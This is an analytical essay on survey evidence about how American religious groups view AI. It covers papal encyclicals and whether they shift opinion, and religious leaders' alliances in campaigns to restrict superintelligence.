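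Atheists backed the law on AI and rights at least as much as any religious group, even though the question listed freedom of religious expression among the rights the law would protect. The wording encourages people to say yes, since it describes AI as raising "serious concerns" before asking their view.

Respondents who didn't fit any of the listed religions could only choose "other", and 249 did. That group probably mixes Latter-day Saints and Orthodox Christians with people who have no religion but wouldn't call themselves atheists. Many nonreligious Americans don't call themselves atheists, so comparing Christians with the 90 atheists isn't the same as comparing religious and nonreligious people.

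Religion, or something correlated with it, does seem to matter on economic questions. When the pollsters asked about taxing big technology companies to pay every American a basic income if AI eliminates millions of jobs, 81 percent of atheists were in favor, compared with 64 percent of evangelicals and 53 percent of other Protestants. Politics is a likely reason, because 71 percent of the atheists had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 69 percent of the evangelicals had voted for Donald Trump.

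A January 2024 American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults found a clearer religious gap. The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public* (2024) reports average ratings on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Practicing Christians averaged 3.4 on the statement that the bad from AI outweighs the good, compared with 3.1 for non-practicing Christians and 2.9 for non-Christians. Practicing Christians were also less optimistic than non-Christians about AI's benefits (2.6 against 2.8) and agreed more strongly that it would raise unemployment (3.7 against 3.3).

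The differences are modest. On a scale with a midpoint of 3, practicing Christians leaned slightly toward pessimism and non-Christians were close to neutral. The gap on unemployment is a little surprising, since no Christian doctrine predicts how many jobs AI will destroy. Practicing Christians may have been gloomier about AI in general, or they may have been older or had different jobs.

In the American Bible Society's *New Study Indicates More Fear than Hope in Regard to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), John Farquhar Plake, editor in chief of the survey series, said that people of faith felt the same unease about AI as everyone else, "but more so."

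By January 2026, the pattern had reversed on optimism. The society surveyed 2,649 adults that month. K-LOVE's *New Data* (2026), the society's announcement as printed by a Christian radio network, states that "Scripture engaged" people were more optimistic about the benefits of using AI than other adults. The society gives this label to people who score highly on questions about how often they read the Bible and how much its message affects them. In 2024, people with this label had scored 2.5 on optimism, against 2.8 for the public.

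There are reasons to be cautious about the reversal. The announcement doesn't give the size of the new gap, and optimism about benefits doesn't rule out worry, since a person can expect AI to find new medicines and also fear for her job. If more young men took up Bible reading between the surveys, the average Bible reader could also have become keener on AI without anyone changing their mind. Still, it is out of date to present the 2024 finding as a settled fact about Christians.

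### Using AI and worrying about it

One possible reason for the change is that practicing Christians have taken up AI faster than other people. In November 2025, Barna, a research firm that specializes in faith, surveyed 1,514 US adults online. Forty-four percent of practicing Christians said they used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31 percent of all adults and 29 percent of non-practicing Christians. At work, the figures were 39 percent for practicing Christians and 26 percent for all adults.

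Barna did the research in partnership with Gloo, which sells AI products to churches and would benefit from a finding that Christians like AI. Barna reports a margin of error of two points, but the standard formula gives 2.5 for a random sample of that size, and more for practicing Christians alone. A 13-point gap is probably too big to be sampling error, but Barna doesn't report whether it remains after adjusting for age, income or education.

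Another survey gives some support to Barna's findings. About a third of practicing Christians told Barna that they had turned to AI for spiritual guidance or questions about the Bible in the past month. In the American Bible Society's 2026 survey, conducted two months after Barna's, 32 percent of Scripture-engaged people said they used AI at least monthly to gain insight into the Bible, according to K-LOVE.

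Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God but use it* reports that 83 percent of practicing Christians feared that AI would misinterpret Scripture, and 73 percent feared that it might make people lose their faith. Yet 48 percent trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. Because 83 and 48 add up to 131, at least 31 percent must both fear that AI will misinterpret Scripture and trust it with their spiritual growth. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, called the data "genuinely confounding."

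People can use AI to study Scripture and still worry that it will misinterpret it. People often trust themselves with things they wouldn't trust to others. A woman who has studied the Bible for thirty years may be confident that she would notice a chatbot's mistakes, but worry that a new convert wouldn't. Some users may worry because they have caught AI misquoting a verse. Pollsters who offer a list of possible worries also tend to get a lot of agreement. Christian Daily reports that 74 percent of all US adults worried about AI misinterpreting Scripture, a figure that almost certainly includes people who never read the Bible.

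Pastors have the same mixed feelings. Ninety-four percent of those Barna surveyed in December 2025 worried that AI would misread Scripture. But Barna's research also found that most pastors don't want AI to avoid hard theological questions altogether (Mbah, *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*, November 2026).

Christians who use AI and fear it are behaving much as other Americans do. Rainie and Anderson found that 65 percent of American adults had used a chatbot in the past week and 64 percent thought AI would undermine human purpose, so at least 29 percent were in both groups. Thirty-nine percent of users felt they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers but kept using them.

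Catholics had a similar mixture of acceptance and caution before Pope Leo published his encyclical on AI. ACS Technologies surveyed 1,500 Americans in March 2026, two months before the encyclical. About 21 percent of the responses, or roughly 315, came from Catholics, according to the company's *What Catholics Have Told Us About AI*. Its *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) concludes that Catholics accepted AI as a tool for ministry but not as a substitute for human connection, which is close to Leo's own view. The company sells church management software, so it has an interest in Catholics welcoming church technology.

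### How a gap can appear with no religious cause

People who use AI a lot tend to be less worried about it, and religious groups differ in how much they use it. This can make some religious groups more worried than others for reasons unrelated to religion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of regular AI users and 60 percent of other people are worried about AI, and that faith makes no difference to these rates. Suppose also that 60 percent of the members of one church use AI regularly, compared with 30 percent in another.

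- In the first church, 48 percent are worried (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60).
- In the second church, 54 percent are worried (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60).

Regular AI users are equally likely to be worried in either church, and the same is true of nonusers. A pollster who didn't separate the two groups would find a six-point gap between the churches and might attribute it to what the second church teaches. The gap would disappear if the pollster compared users only with users and nonusers only with nonusers.

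The size of such a gap equals the difference in use multiplied by the difference in worry, which in the example is 30 points times 20 points, or six points. Barna found a 15-point difference in frequent use between practicing and non-practicing Christians. With the same invented rates of worry, that would make practicing Christians only three points less worried (0.15 × 0.20). Differences in use could therefore hide or create a small religious gap in a poll, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of ten points or more.

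Age, sex and education can distort the comparison in the same way. Women are more worried about AI than men on average and, in the United States, have traditionally been more religious. If a survey finds religious people slightly more worried, that could be because a larger share of them are women.

Adjusting for such traits can also remove a real effect of religion. For example, a man might stop using chatbots after his pastor calls them idols, then grow more worried because he hears about them only from the pulpit. His religion caused both changes. If a researcher compares him only with other people who don't use AI, his worry looks ordinary for a nonuser, and the pastor's influence disappears from the results. Adjusting for age is safe because religion can't change it, but adjusting for AI use or trust in science is riskier because religion may affect both.

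### Studies that hold other traits equal

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, analyzed a survey of 1,330 US adults from May 2024. The sample matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race, although its members had joined a commercial panel and were not a random draw. Respondents rated how religious they were from 1 to 7. They also rated their concern, on another scale from 1 to 7, about eight possible outcomes of AI:

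- a robot that recommends their cancer treatment
- the loss of a satisfying job
- fake images that influence an election
- AI phone scams
- software that leads to over-policing
- kindergarteners who prefer robot friends to people
- robots that become conscious
- robots that care for the elderly

Palm and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much an answer changes with one trait while holding the others equal. Each extra point of religiosity was associated with 0.08 points more concern. A person at the top of the religiosity scale would therefore score about half a point higher than an otherwise similar person at the bottom (6 × 0.08 = 0.48). Women scored 0.27 higher than similar men, and people with experience of tools like ChatGPT scored 0.26 lower than those without. The difference associated with religiosity was real but small, given an average concern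 score of 4.45.

The link disappeared for questions about AI as a whole. More religious people were no more likely to oppose the further development of AI (a difference of 0.01 per point of religiosity) or to think its risks outweighed its benefits (also 0.01). They expected AI's effects on jobs, health care and similar matters to be very slightly better than less religious people did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

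The choice of outcomes is a likely explanation. Several of the eight outcomes put a machine where people expect a person, such as at a sickbed or in a kindergarten, and Christian teaching about embodied relationships would lead someone to dislike this. None of the outcomes describes an AI system that its makers can't control. So the regression gives modest support to the idea that religious people are more bothered by machines that stand in for people, and no support to the idea that they are more inclined to stop AI.

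Two features of the analysis make the effect of religion hard to estimate. Palm and colleagues adjusted for trust in science and for the belief that scientists should understand the problems before they release more AI. If religion makes some people more cautious in general, this adjustment removes that part of its effect, and the true effect would be larger than 0.08. But they also list age among their measures and report no estimate for it. If they left age out of the analysis, some of the 0.08 may be due to age rather than religion.

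Palm and colleagues cite research by Kozak and Fel, who found in 2024 that strongly religious students at Polish universities seemed more prone to fear AI than other students. This may not hold more widely, since students are a narrow group and Poland is unusually Catholic. Palm and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Jackson and colleagues, which used survey data from 68 countries and suggested that exposure to robots and AI may make people less religious. If so, a survey might find that heavy AI users are both less religious and less worried, even if religion has no effect on worry.

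Buyukyazici and Serti (2022), in *Religiosity and Innovation Attitudes*, tried to deal with this problem of direction, though not for AI. Using surveys from 36 European countries between 2002 and 2016, they predicted each person's religiosity from the average among people of the same sex, age group and faith in other countries with the same dominant church. For a Spanish Catholic woman in her thirties, the prediction would come from Catholic women of her age in countries like Italy. Her own personality and experiences can't have affected that average, so if it predicts her attitudes, religion is a more plausible cause.

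They found that religiosity made people somewhat more attached to tradition and rules and less inclined to value freedom, with no clear effect on creativity. These answers were about people's own values and came years before chatbots, so they may not show whether religious people are wary of AI. Valuing tradition evidently doesn't stop people from trying a new tool, since Barna found that the most committed American Christians are among the heaviest users of AI.

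### Extinction, regulation and a pause

None of these surveys measured religious people's views on whether AI might escape human control or whether governments should stop its development. The polling firm Bryson Gillette put such questions to the general public, surveying 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe. Sixty-six percent thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to build superhuman AI.

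Bryson Gillette compares people by party, sex, age, income, education and use of AI. A brief search, mainly of American polls, found no 2026 poll that compares religious groups' views on catastrophic risk, regulation or a pause. One may exist, most likely in another country.

The other breakdowns are not enough to predict confidently what a breakdown by religion would show. Adults who wanted to stop superhuman AI, or to build it only after it is confirmed safe, tended to be older and female, as churchgoers do. Supporters of continued development under current conditions tended to be young and male, but also Republican, and churchgoers are more Republican than average. People who used AI often were more likely to support faster development, and Barna's data suggest that practicing Christians use AI frequently.

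When Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do, 79 percent of those who scored highest saw the risk of extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those who scored lowest. A congregation that has studied AI might therefore be more worried about the danger than one full of enthusiastic users who know little about its abilities.

Religious belief could matter more when the question is whether a machine can feel. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The typical member of the public gave a 25 percent chance that no AI will ever have feelings or perceptions, and the typical researcher gave 10 percent. Forty-one percent of the public and 17 percent of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build AI that has them. Fifty-nine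 percent of the public thought such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without feelings or perceptions.

A Christian's beliefs could be a reason for or against a ban on creating AI with an inner life. Someone certain that only God can give a creature an inner life might think the ban pointless, since no company could break it. Another believer might want it because they see even the attempt as an insult to God. We would learn little from either answer about their views on losing control of ordinary AI, which could happen without the AI feeling anything.

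Pollsters could settle much of this by adding a few questions. If a quarter to a third of adults attend church weekly, a pollster would need roughly 3,700 respondents to be reasonably sure of detecting a five-point gap between them and everyone else on whether to pause AI. Correcting for hard-to-reach groups would raise that number somewhat. The panel that Kennedy and colleagues surveyed in June 2025 was large enough.

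## Do statements by religious leaders change what people think about AI?

Nobody has yet shown that a religious leader changed public opinion about AI. The best chance to test this came on May 25, 2026, when Pope Leo XIV published the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Pollsters were asking Americans about both the pope and AI that week, but they don't seem to have asked who had heard of the encyclical, or tested whether people accept a warning about AI more readily when it comes from the pope. The closest evidence comes from 2015, when several teams studied how Americans responded to *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment and climate change. The teams disagreed about whether it had changed people's views.

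### Trust in Pope Leo

Most Americans like Leo. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 9,750 US adults from May 26 to June 1, starting the day after he published the encyclical, and 61 percent had a favorable opinion of him. That share was almost the same in the summer of 2025, at 62 percent. Over the same period, the share with an unfavorable opinion rose from 8 to 18 percent, and the share who had never heard of him fell from 27 to 19 percent.

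*Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) reports that 78 percent of the 1,848 Catholics in the survey viewed Leo favorably, down from 84 percent the summer before. His favorability was 85 percent among Catholics who go to Mass every week and 73 percent among those who rarely or never go. It fell most among Catholics who are Republican or lean Republican, from 84 to 72 percent, and unfavorable opinions in that group rose from 6 to 22 percent. Among Catholic Democrats, favorable opinions fell from 89 to 84 percent.

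The decline probably has more to do with Iran than with AI. In April Leo spoke out against the war there, and President Trump called him "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy". Thirty-nine percent of Catholic Republicans told Pew that Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration. Pew had last measured Leo's ratings almost a year earlier, so nobody can separate the effect of the encyclical from that of his quarrel with Trump.

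The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,604 adult citizens from May 29 to June 1. Fifty-five percent viewed Leo favorably and 23 percent unfavorably, a net rating of plus 32, the highest of the 23 public figures listed. *Poll* (Scanlon, 2026), a report for the Catholic agency OSV News, gave net ratings of plus 37 for Leo and minus 17 for Trump, but the published percentages work out to plus 32 and minus 22. The gap between the two men is 54 points either way.

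None of these questions was about trusting Leo on AI, which is the kind of trust that matters here, but researchers have asked the equivalent question about climate change. In 2015, 62 percent of Americans trusted Francis as a source of information on global warming, according to Climate Access' *The Francis Effect*, a summary of research at Yale and George Mason universities. Going to Mass every week made little difference. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, report that Catholics who went weekly scored 2.83 on a four-point scale of trust in Francis on this subject, compared with 2.53 for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance.

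### Who heard about the encyclical?

No pollster seems to have published a measure of how many people have heard of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. In a Pew survey, about 80 percent of American adults had heard of Leo himself. The share who have heard of the encyclical is probably far lower, because many people could name the pope without knowing that he had written about AI. Nine percent of Catholics and 15 percent of Hispanic Catholics had never heard of him. In a 2025 poll that Catholic World Report covered, only 7 percent of US Catholics knew a lot about Leo, and a quarter knew nothing.

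The encyclical spread online. Associated Press' *'Love My Woke Pope'* (2026) describes a video in which Isabel Thurston, a 27-year-old comedian from Boston, drinks margaritas with a friend while they study printed pages of it. The video had more than 3 million views on Instagram, but that count can include repeat views by the same person. Instagram also picks videos that it expects each user to like, so the audience may have been mostly people who already agreed.

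The 2015 climate encyclical gives a better idea of how many people a papal letter reaches. About a month after it came out, a poll by Yale researchers and the Associated Press-NORC Center found that fewer than one in three Americans knew of Francis's efforts to make global warming a priority for the Church (*New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical on climate change*, 2015). *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) reports that 40 percent of Catholics knew of them, and that only 23 percent of those had heard about them at Mass. Together, these figures imply that about 9 percent of all Catholics had heard the message in church.

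Few priests preached about Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato Si'*. By October 2015, after Francis had visited the United States, 56 percent of American Catholics had heard about his views on climate through the media (Religion News Service, *Pope moves needle on global warming a little*, 2015). But when Georgetown University researchers polled 1,342 Catholics in December 2023, only 33 percent knew of the encyclical (Our Sunday Visitor, *US Catholics say environmental justice is important*).

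Catholics therefore seem to learn about papal teaching on public issues mostly from the news. Journalists choose the parts that will interest readers and usually quote a critic, so people may hear the rebuttal along with the message. Leo's call to "disarm" AI fits a headline better than his argument about who chooses a machine's values.

### Polls on AI before and after the encyclical

YouGov happened to ask Americans about the speed of AI development two weeks before the encyclical and again a few days after it. YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* reports the first poll, from May 9 to 11, and YouGov (2026) reports the second.

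| Pace of AI | May 9–11 | May 29–June 1 | May 29–June 1, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Too fast** | 71% | 65% | 74% |
| **About right** | 27% | 22% | 25% |
| **Too slow** | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| **Don't know** | Apparently not an option | 12% | – |

The drop in worry about AI between the first two columns probably comes from a difference in answer options rather than from the papal warning. The answers in the first poll add up to 100 percent, so YouGov apparently gave people no way to say they didn't know. Among people who gave an opinion in the second poll, 74 percent thought AI was moving too fast. That is indistinguishable from the 71 percent in the first poll, since the second poll's margin of error is 3.5 points.

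Even a clear rise would have been weak evidence unless it was larger among Catholics than among other people, and a poll of 1,604 people probably includes only about 300 Catholics. With groups that small, only a shift of ten points or so would be distinguishable from chance.

Other organizations compared the encyclical with polls they had already taken. The Weirton Daily Times article *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026) relied mainly on surveys from Elon University. In a survey of 1,005 Americans released the previous September, more than half expected AI to do more harm than good to human abilities such as empathy and deep thinking. Jason Husser, who directs the Elon poll, also mentioned an April 2026 survey in which North Carolinians opposed data centers by a wide margin. ACS Technologies, the church software company, wrote that its March survey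 "closely mirrors" themes in the encyclical.

None of these surveys can show that Leo influenced anyone, because people answered them before he published the encyclical. It also covers so many topics, from data labeling to war, that the results of nearly any poll about AI will match some parts of it and conflict with others. One ACS result fits poorly with the wariness Leo recommends, since respondents ranked AI as less likely to lie than politicians, lawyers and news anchors.

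These polls could still be useful as baselines. If Elon University asked the same 1,005 people the same questions again, and also asked whether they had heard of the encyclical, it could at least see whether those who had heard of it changed their views more than those who hadn't.

### Agreeing with the pope without knowing it

The Economist/YouGov poll came closest to testing Leo's message itself. The pollsters adapted five statements about AI from public figures and asked people whether they agreed, without saying where the statements came from:

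- Eighty-three percent agreed with Leo that AI feels no joy or pain and doesn't know from within what love or friendship means.
- Sixty-one percent agreed with him that we can embrace AI to relieve suffering, so long as we keep our capacity for relationship and love.
- Sixty-five percent agreed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up ways of doing things that we can't yet imagine.
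- Fifty-four percent agreed with Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI will change jobs as earlier tools did.
- Twenty-two percent agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on earth will die. Fifty percent disagreed.

Scanlon wrote that Americans "agreed with Pope Leo", but the people polled agreed with his statements without knowing they were his. The poll therefore measures how much people like the message without his name attached. To measure the effect of the messenger, the pollsters would also have had to show the same words to other people with Leo's name attached. No published experiment seems to have done this with an AI message from any religious leader, though it would be inexpensive. If YouGov had added Leo's name for a random half of its sample, it could have detected a difference of roughly seven points or more on the statement about relieving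 suffering.

People agreed with Pope Leo's statements about AI at similar rates whether or not they liked him. YouGov takes this as a sign that these ideas are less polarizing than the rest of his papacy. That seems right about the ideas, but a Republican who dislikes the pope might agree with an unattributed statement and then reject it after learning who wrote it.

Leo's two statements are also easy to agree with. An AI company's executive could accept both and change nothing. Yudkowsky's statement, about a superintelligence that kills everyone, was the one that divided people, and Leo left that subject out of the encyclical. He therefore addressed questions on which most Americans already agreed with him, and not the one on which a trusted voice could have changed the most minds.

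### Did Pope Francis change minds about climate change?

The most favorable evidence comes from a survey that questioned the same people twice. For George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015), researchers there and at Yale surveyed about 900 Americans in the spring of 2015, before Pope Francis released *Laudato Si'*, and again in the fall, just after his visit to the United States. The share who thought global warming was happening rose from 62 to 66 percent among all Americans and from 64 to 74 percent among Catholics, according to Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*. The researchers concluded that Francis had contributed to the change.

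The larger rise among Catholics is what one would expect if Francis had changed people's views. But a panel of 900 probably includes only about 200 Catholics, so part of the gap could be chance. The interviews were also seven months apart, and in between Francis had spoken to the United Nations as well as publishing the encyclical. Other events could also have affected opinion. Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* gives Francis some of the credit for a jump in belief that the planet was warming, recorded in a separate survey by the University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College, but it also mentions severe droughts.

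The panel's members were less sure that Francis had affected them. Thirty-five percent of Catholics said that his position had influenced their views, though most of these said only "a little". Half of Catholics reported no impact, and just 4 percent said their views on the subject had changed in the past year (National Catholic Reporter). That 4 percent is hard to reconcile with a ten-point rise in belief. Some people may have forgotten what they used to think, and others may not count moving from "not sure" to "yes" as a change.

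Among all Americans, 17 percent said Francis had influenced them. Half of this group became more concerned about global warming and 8 percent became less concerned. If people can judge accurately what influenced them, Francis made about 8 or 9 percent of the public more concerned and about 1 percent less concerned.

Schonfeld and Winter-Levy looked for the pope's effect on climate attitudes among Catholics who attend church at least once a week, where it should be strongest. They compared how much these Catholics' views changed between March and October 2015 with how much everyone else's did. An outside event that moved the whole country would have moved both groups, so any extra change among the churchgoers would more plausibly come from the pope. Weekly churchgoers shifted further toward supporting action on climate change, by more than chance would easily explain. They also became more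 likely to call global warming a religious issue, and the skeptics among them became more certain that it was happening, but these two findings fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067 and p = 0.079).

The data seem to come from the same panel of about 900, so this is more a closer look at the first result than a second confirmation of it. A panel that size probably includes fewer than a hundred Catholics who attend church weekly, of whom perhaps a couple of dozen are skeptics. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy point out that their comparison could also understate the effect, since other Americans heard the pope too.

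People who became surer that the planet was warming also became more supportive of climate policy, while those who came to see warming as a religious issue showed little or no increase in support. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that believers respond more to being convinced that a danger is real than to being told they have a duty, which is relevant to anyone writing a sermon about AI.

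### The case that the encyclical backfired

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that concern about climate change did not rise after the encyclical came out, either among the public or among Catholics. They telephoned 1,381 people in the week before its release and 1,374 different people in the two weeks after, including 711 extra Catholics to study that group properly. After the release, 29 percent had heard of the encyclical. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned about climate change than liberals who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also rated Francis as less credible on climate change.

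Li and colleagues explain this as cross-pressure. Conservative Catholics are pulled both ways when the pope and their party disagree, and doubting the pope's competence on science is easier than leaving the party. Some politicians had already set an example. Jeb Bush, a Catholic then running for president, said he didn't get his economic policy from the pope.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, Li says that the appeal "backfired" with conservatives. The study can't quite establish that, because the people who had heard of the encyclical were not a random group. A daily Rush Limbaugh listener, for example, would have heard of it, since conservative radio hosts attacked it as sympathy for Marxism, and was probably a firmer climate skeptic than his neighbors before it was published. Conservatives who had heard of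 the encyclical could therefore be more skeptical than those who hadn't, even if it had no effect on their views. Li and colleagues adjusted for the use of conservative and liberal media, but only by counting which kinds people had used at all in the past week.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Li's team stopped interviewing in early July, while the panel's second round came after Francis had toured the country. A modest gain among a small group of devout Catholics would also hardly show up in an average for all Catholics, especially if conservatives were moving the other way. My best reading is that the climate encyclical probably shifted the views of some weekly churchgoers slightly, did little to change anyone else's, and lowered the pope's standing with some conservatives.

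Any gain may also have been brief. YouGov found in June 2015 that Francis's message had shifted the views of some Catholics, and even some Republicans, about as much as a report from American government scientists had in January. The effect of that report soon wore off.

Experiments avoid the problem that people who hear a religious leader's statement may differ from those who don't. Jacobs's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* describes one in which people who briefly saw a photograph of Francis became more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. Because a photograph contains no argument, this is the closest thing to a test of the messenger alone. But in Schonfeld and Winter-Levy's data, that sort of change in how people see an issue did little to increase support for policy.

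### What carries over to AI

The conservative backlash against *Laudato Si'* depended on climate change already being a party issue. Before the encyclical, 62 percent of Catholic Democrats and 24 percent of Catholic Republicans believed that people were warming the planet. The parties are closer on AI. In the poll taken just after Leo's encyclical, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. A Catholic Republican who worries about AI can agree with both the pope and his friends, so he has much less reason to dismiss the pope as uninformed.

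That could change. Trump's cabinet was divided over the encyclical in May. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, said it sounded "very profound", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum dismissed it as "editorializing". Since then Trump has told the United Nations that he won't rein AI in. The war with Iran had already become a dispute between Trump and Pope Leo, and when YouGov (2026) asked Americans in April whose side they were on, Republicans chose Trump and Vance over Leo by 66 percent to 10. If the same thing happened with AI, Leo's support for slower development could make some Republicans more supportive of fast development.

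Leo also has less room to persuade people about AI than Francis had on climate change, because about two-thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too quickly. He might still prompt those people to act. Myers and colleagues, who worked on the 2015 panel, concluded in 2017 that Francis's message had led Americans who were already convinced about climate change to take certain kinds of action. Leo may be more likely to have that effect than to change opinions, and an opinion poll wouldn't measure it.

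Francis could also point to a scientific consensus on climate change, and support for climate policy seems to have risen because people's beliefs about the facts changed. Leo wrote that nobody fully understands how AI works, and he made few factual claims that would challenge a skeptic. Experts disagree about loss of control, so a pope who took up the subject could report their fears but not a settled finding.

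All of this evidence is about popes. A Baptist pastor who knows his church members personally may influence them more than any distant leader, or they may think he should stick to the Bible. Nobody seems to have tested whether local pastors change what their members think about AI.

### Does thinking about God make people trust AI?

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright report eight experiments with 2,462 people. They prompted some participants to think about God, then offered participants advice from a person or an AI system on subjects such as films, food, investment funds and dental treatment. Those who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendation. Karataş and Cutright suggest that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make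 mistakes, which weakens their preference for human advice. They also found a similar pattern in the use of automated financial advice among more than 53,000 people in 21 countries.

If that were right, a sermon against AI could partly undermine its own message. Calling chatbots a false god, for example, would make the congregation think about God, which would leave them slightly more open to a chatbot's advice on subjects such as pensions.

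This finding is in doubt, however. In 2024 the psychologist Don Moore and colleagues reported in the same journal, *PNAS*, that they could not reproduce the effect. The original result was also about everyday recommendations, not the dangers of AI.

### Does AI weaken religion?

AI may also influence religion. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues assembled four datasets covering more than 3 million people. Religion had declined faster in countries and metropolitan areas with more robots and AI, and people more exposed to these technologies tended to become less religious. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for wealth and for other technology such as electricity and telecommunications, and an experiment gave similar results. The researchers suggest that people have traditionally turned to God for help with problems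 beyond human ability, and that these problems seem more solvable to people who live and work around capable machines.

Most of the data come from before chatbots were common, when automation often meant robots in car factories. Places with many robots also differ from other places in ways that are hard to adjust for completely. According to Barna, the most committed American Christians now use AI more than other people do, so AI doesn't seem to be making them leave church so far.

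Jackson worked on another 2023 study, which tested whether people respond differently to robot and human preachers. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, researchers randomly assigned worshippers to hear a sermon from a robot or a human priest. Those who heard the robot found the preacher less credible and showed less commitment afterwards. Visitors to the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto, where the robot Mindar preaches, also found it less credible than the human priests. So who delivers a religious message can matter a good deal, but nobody has measured this for a message about AI.

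If AI does slowly weaken religion, it will also make the influence of religious leaders harder to measure. Suppose the churchgoers most enthusiastic about AI stop attending between 2026 and 2031. The remaining churchgoers will be more worried about AI on average, and a pollster comparing the two years might attribute the change to preachers. Only a survey that follows the same people, including those who leave, could distinguish a change in people's views from a change in who attends.

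## Which alliances have religious groups formed over AI?

Religious leaders can affect the debate about AI without changing their followers' minds, by joining people who are already trying to influence it. Some have sided with campaigners who want to stop the development of superintelligence, some advise the companies that might build it, and a few do both.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

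In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". It had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by another group, Ekō.

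*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists three religious figures among the call's notable signers: Paolo Benanti, the friar who advises the Vatican; Johnnie Moore, who had helped lead the evangelical letter to Trump that May; and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. They joined AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

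The signers understood the statement differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines unnecessary as well as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Someone who thinks building such a machine is immoral may still object if engineers make it safe. Kim objected to rushing to build machines that people cannot control, which is closer to Russell's view.

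Kim and Moore signed a second statement in Rome the same month, at a summit hosted by the American Security Foundation. Other signers included Rabbi David Bashevkin and Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute (Christian Daily, *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). Two conservative scholars, Ryan T. Anderson and Carter Snead of the Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington, also signed (*EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI*, 2025). The signers asked that AI respect human dignity and stay under human control, which is much easier to accept than a prohibition.

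### Unions, parents and populists

The broadest coalition appeared in March 2026. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the coalition's declaration has 34 principles under five themes, from human control to corporate accountability. One principle repeats the October demand on superintelligence almost word for word.

The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include:

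- **Religious groups and leaders:** Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders, the Latter-day Saint group Faith Matters, the Catholic magazine New Polity, Kim, the Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot and Rabbi Geoff Mitelman
- **Unions:** the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA
- **Child-safety groups:** Parents RISE! and the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, represented by Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot
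- **Populist conservatives:** Bannon and the radio host Glenn Beck

Some of the principles would be awkward for a pro-business evangelical. The signers want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and they want the wealth that AI creates to be "shared broadly". They don't say how, so a socialist can take the phrase to mean taxation and a supporter of free markets can take it to mean economic growth. Project Liberty Institute, one of the endorsers, added a note that the liability provisions would need more work before they became policy.

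### Who recruited whom, and who paid

The Future of Life Institute spent more than a year meeting religious leaders before the October statement. William Jones, who runs its religious work, held or joined events in Cambridge, Washington, Nigeria and Rome in 2024. In July 2025 he led sessions in Nairobi for 25 African bishops and archbishops, according to the institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*. Moore spoke on a panel with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, at the Washington event where the evangelical letter to Trump was launched.

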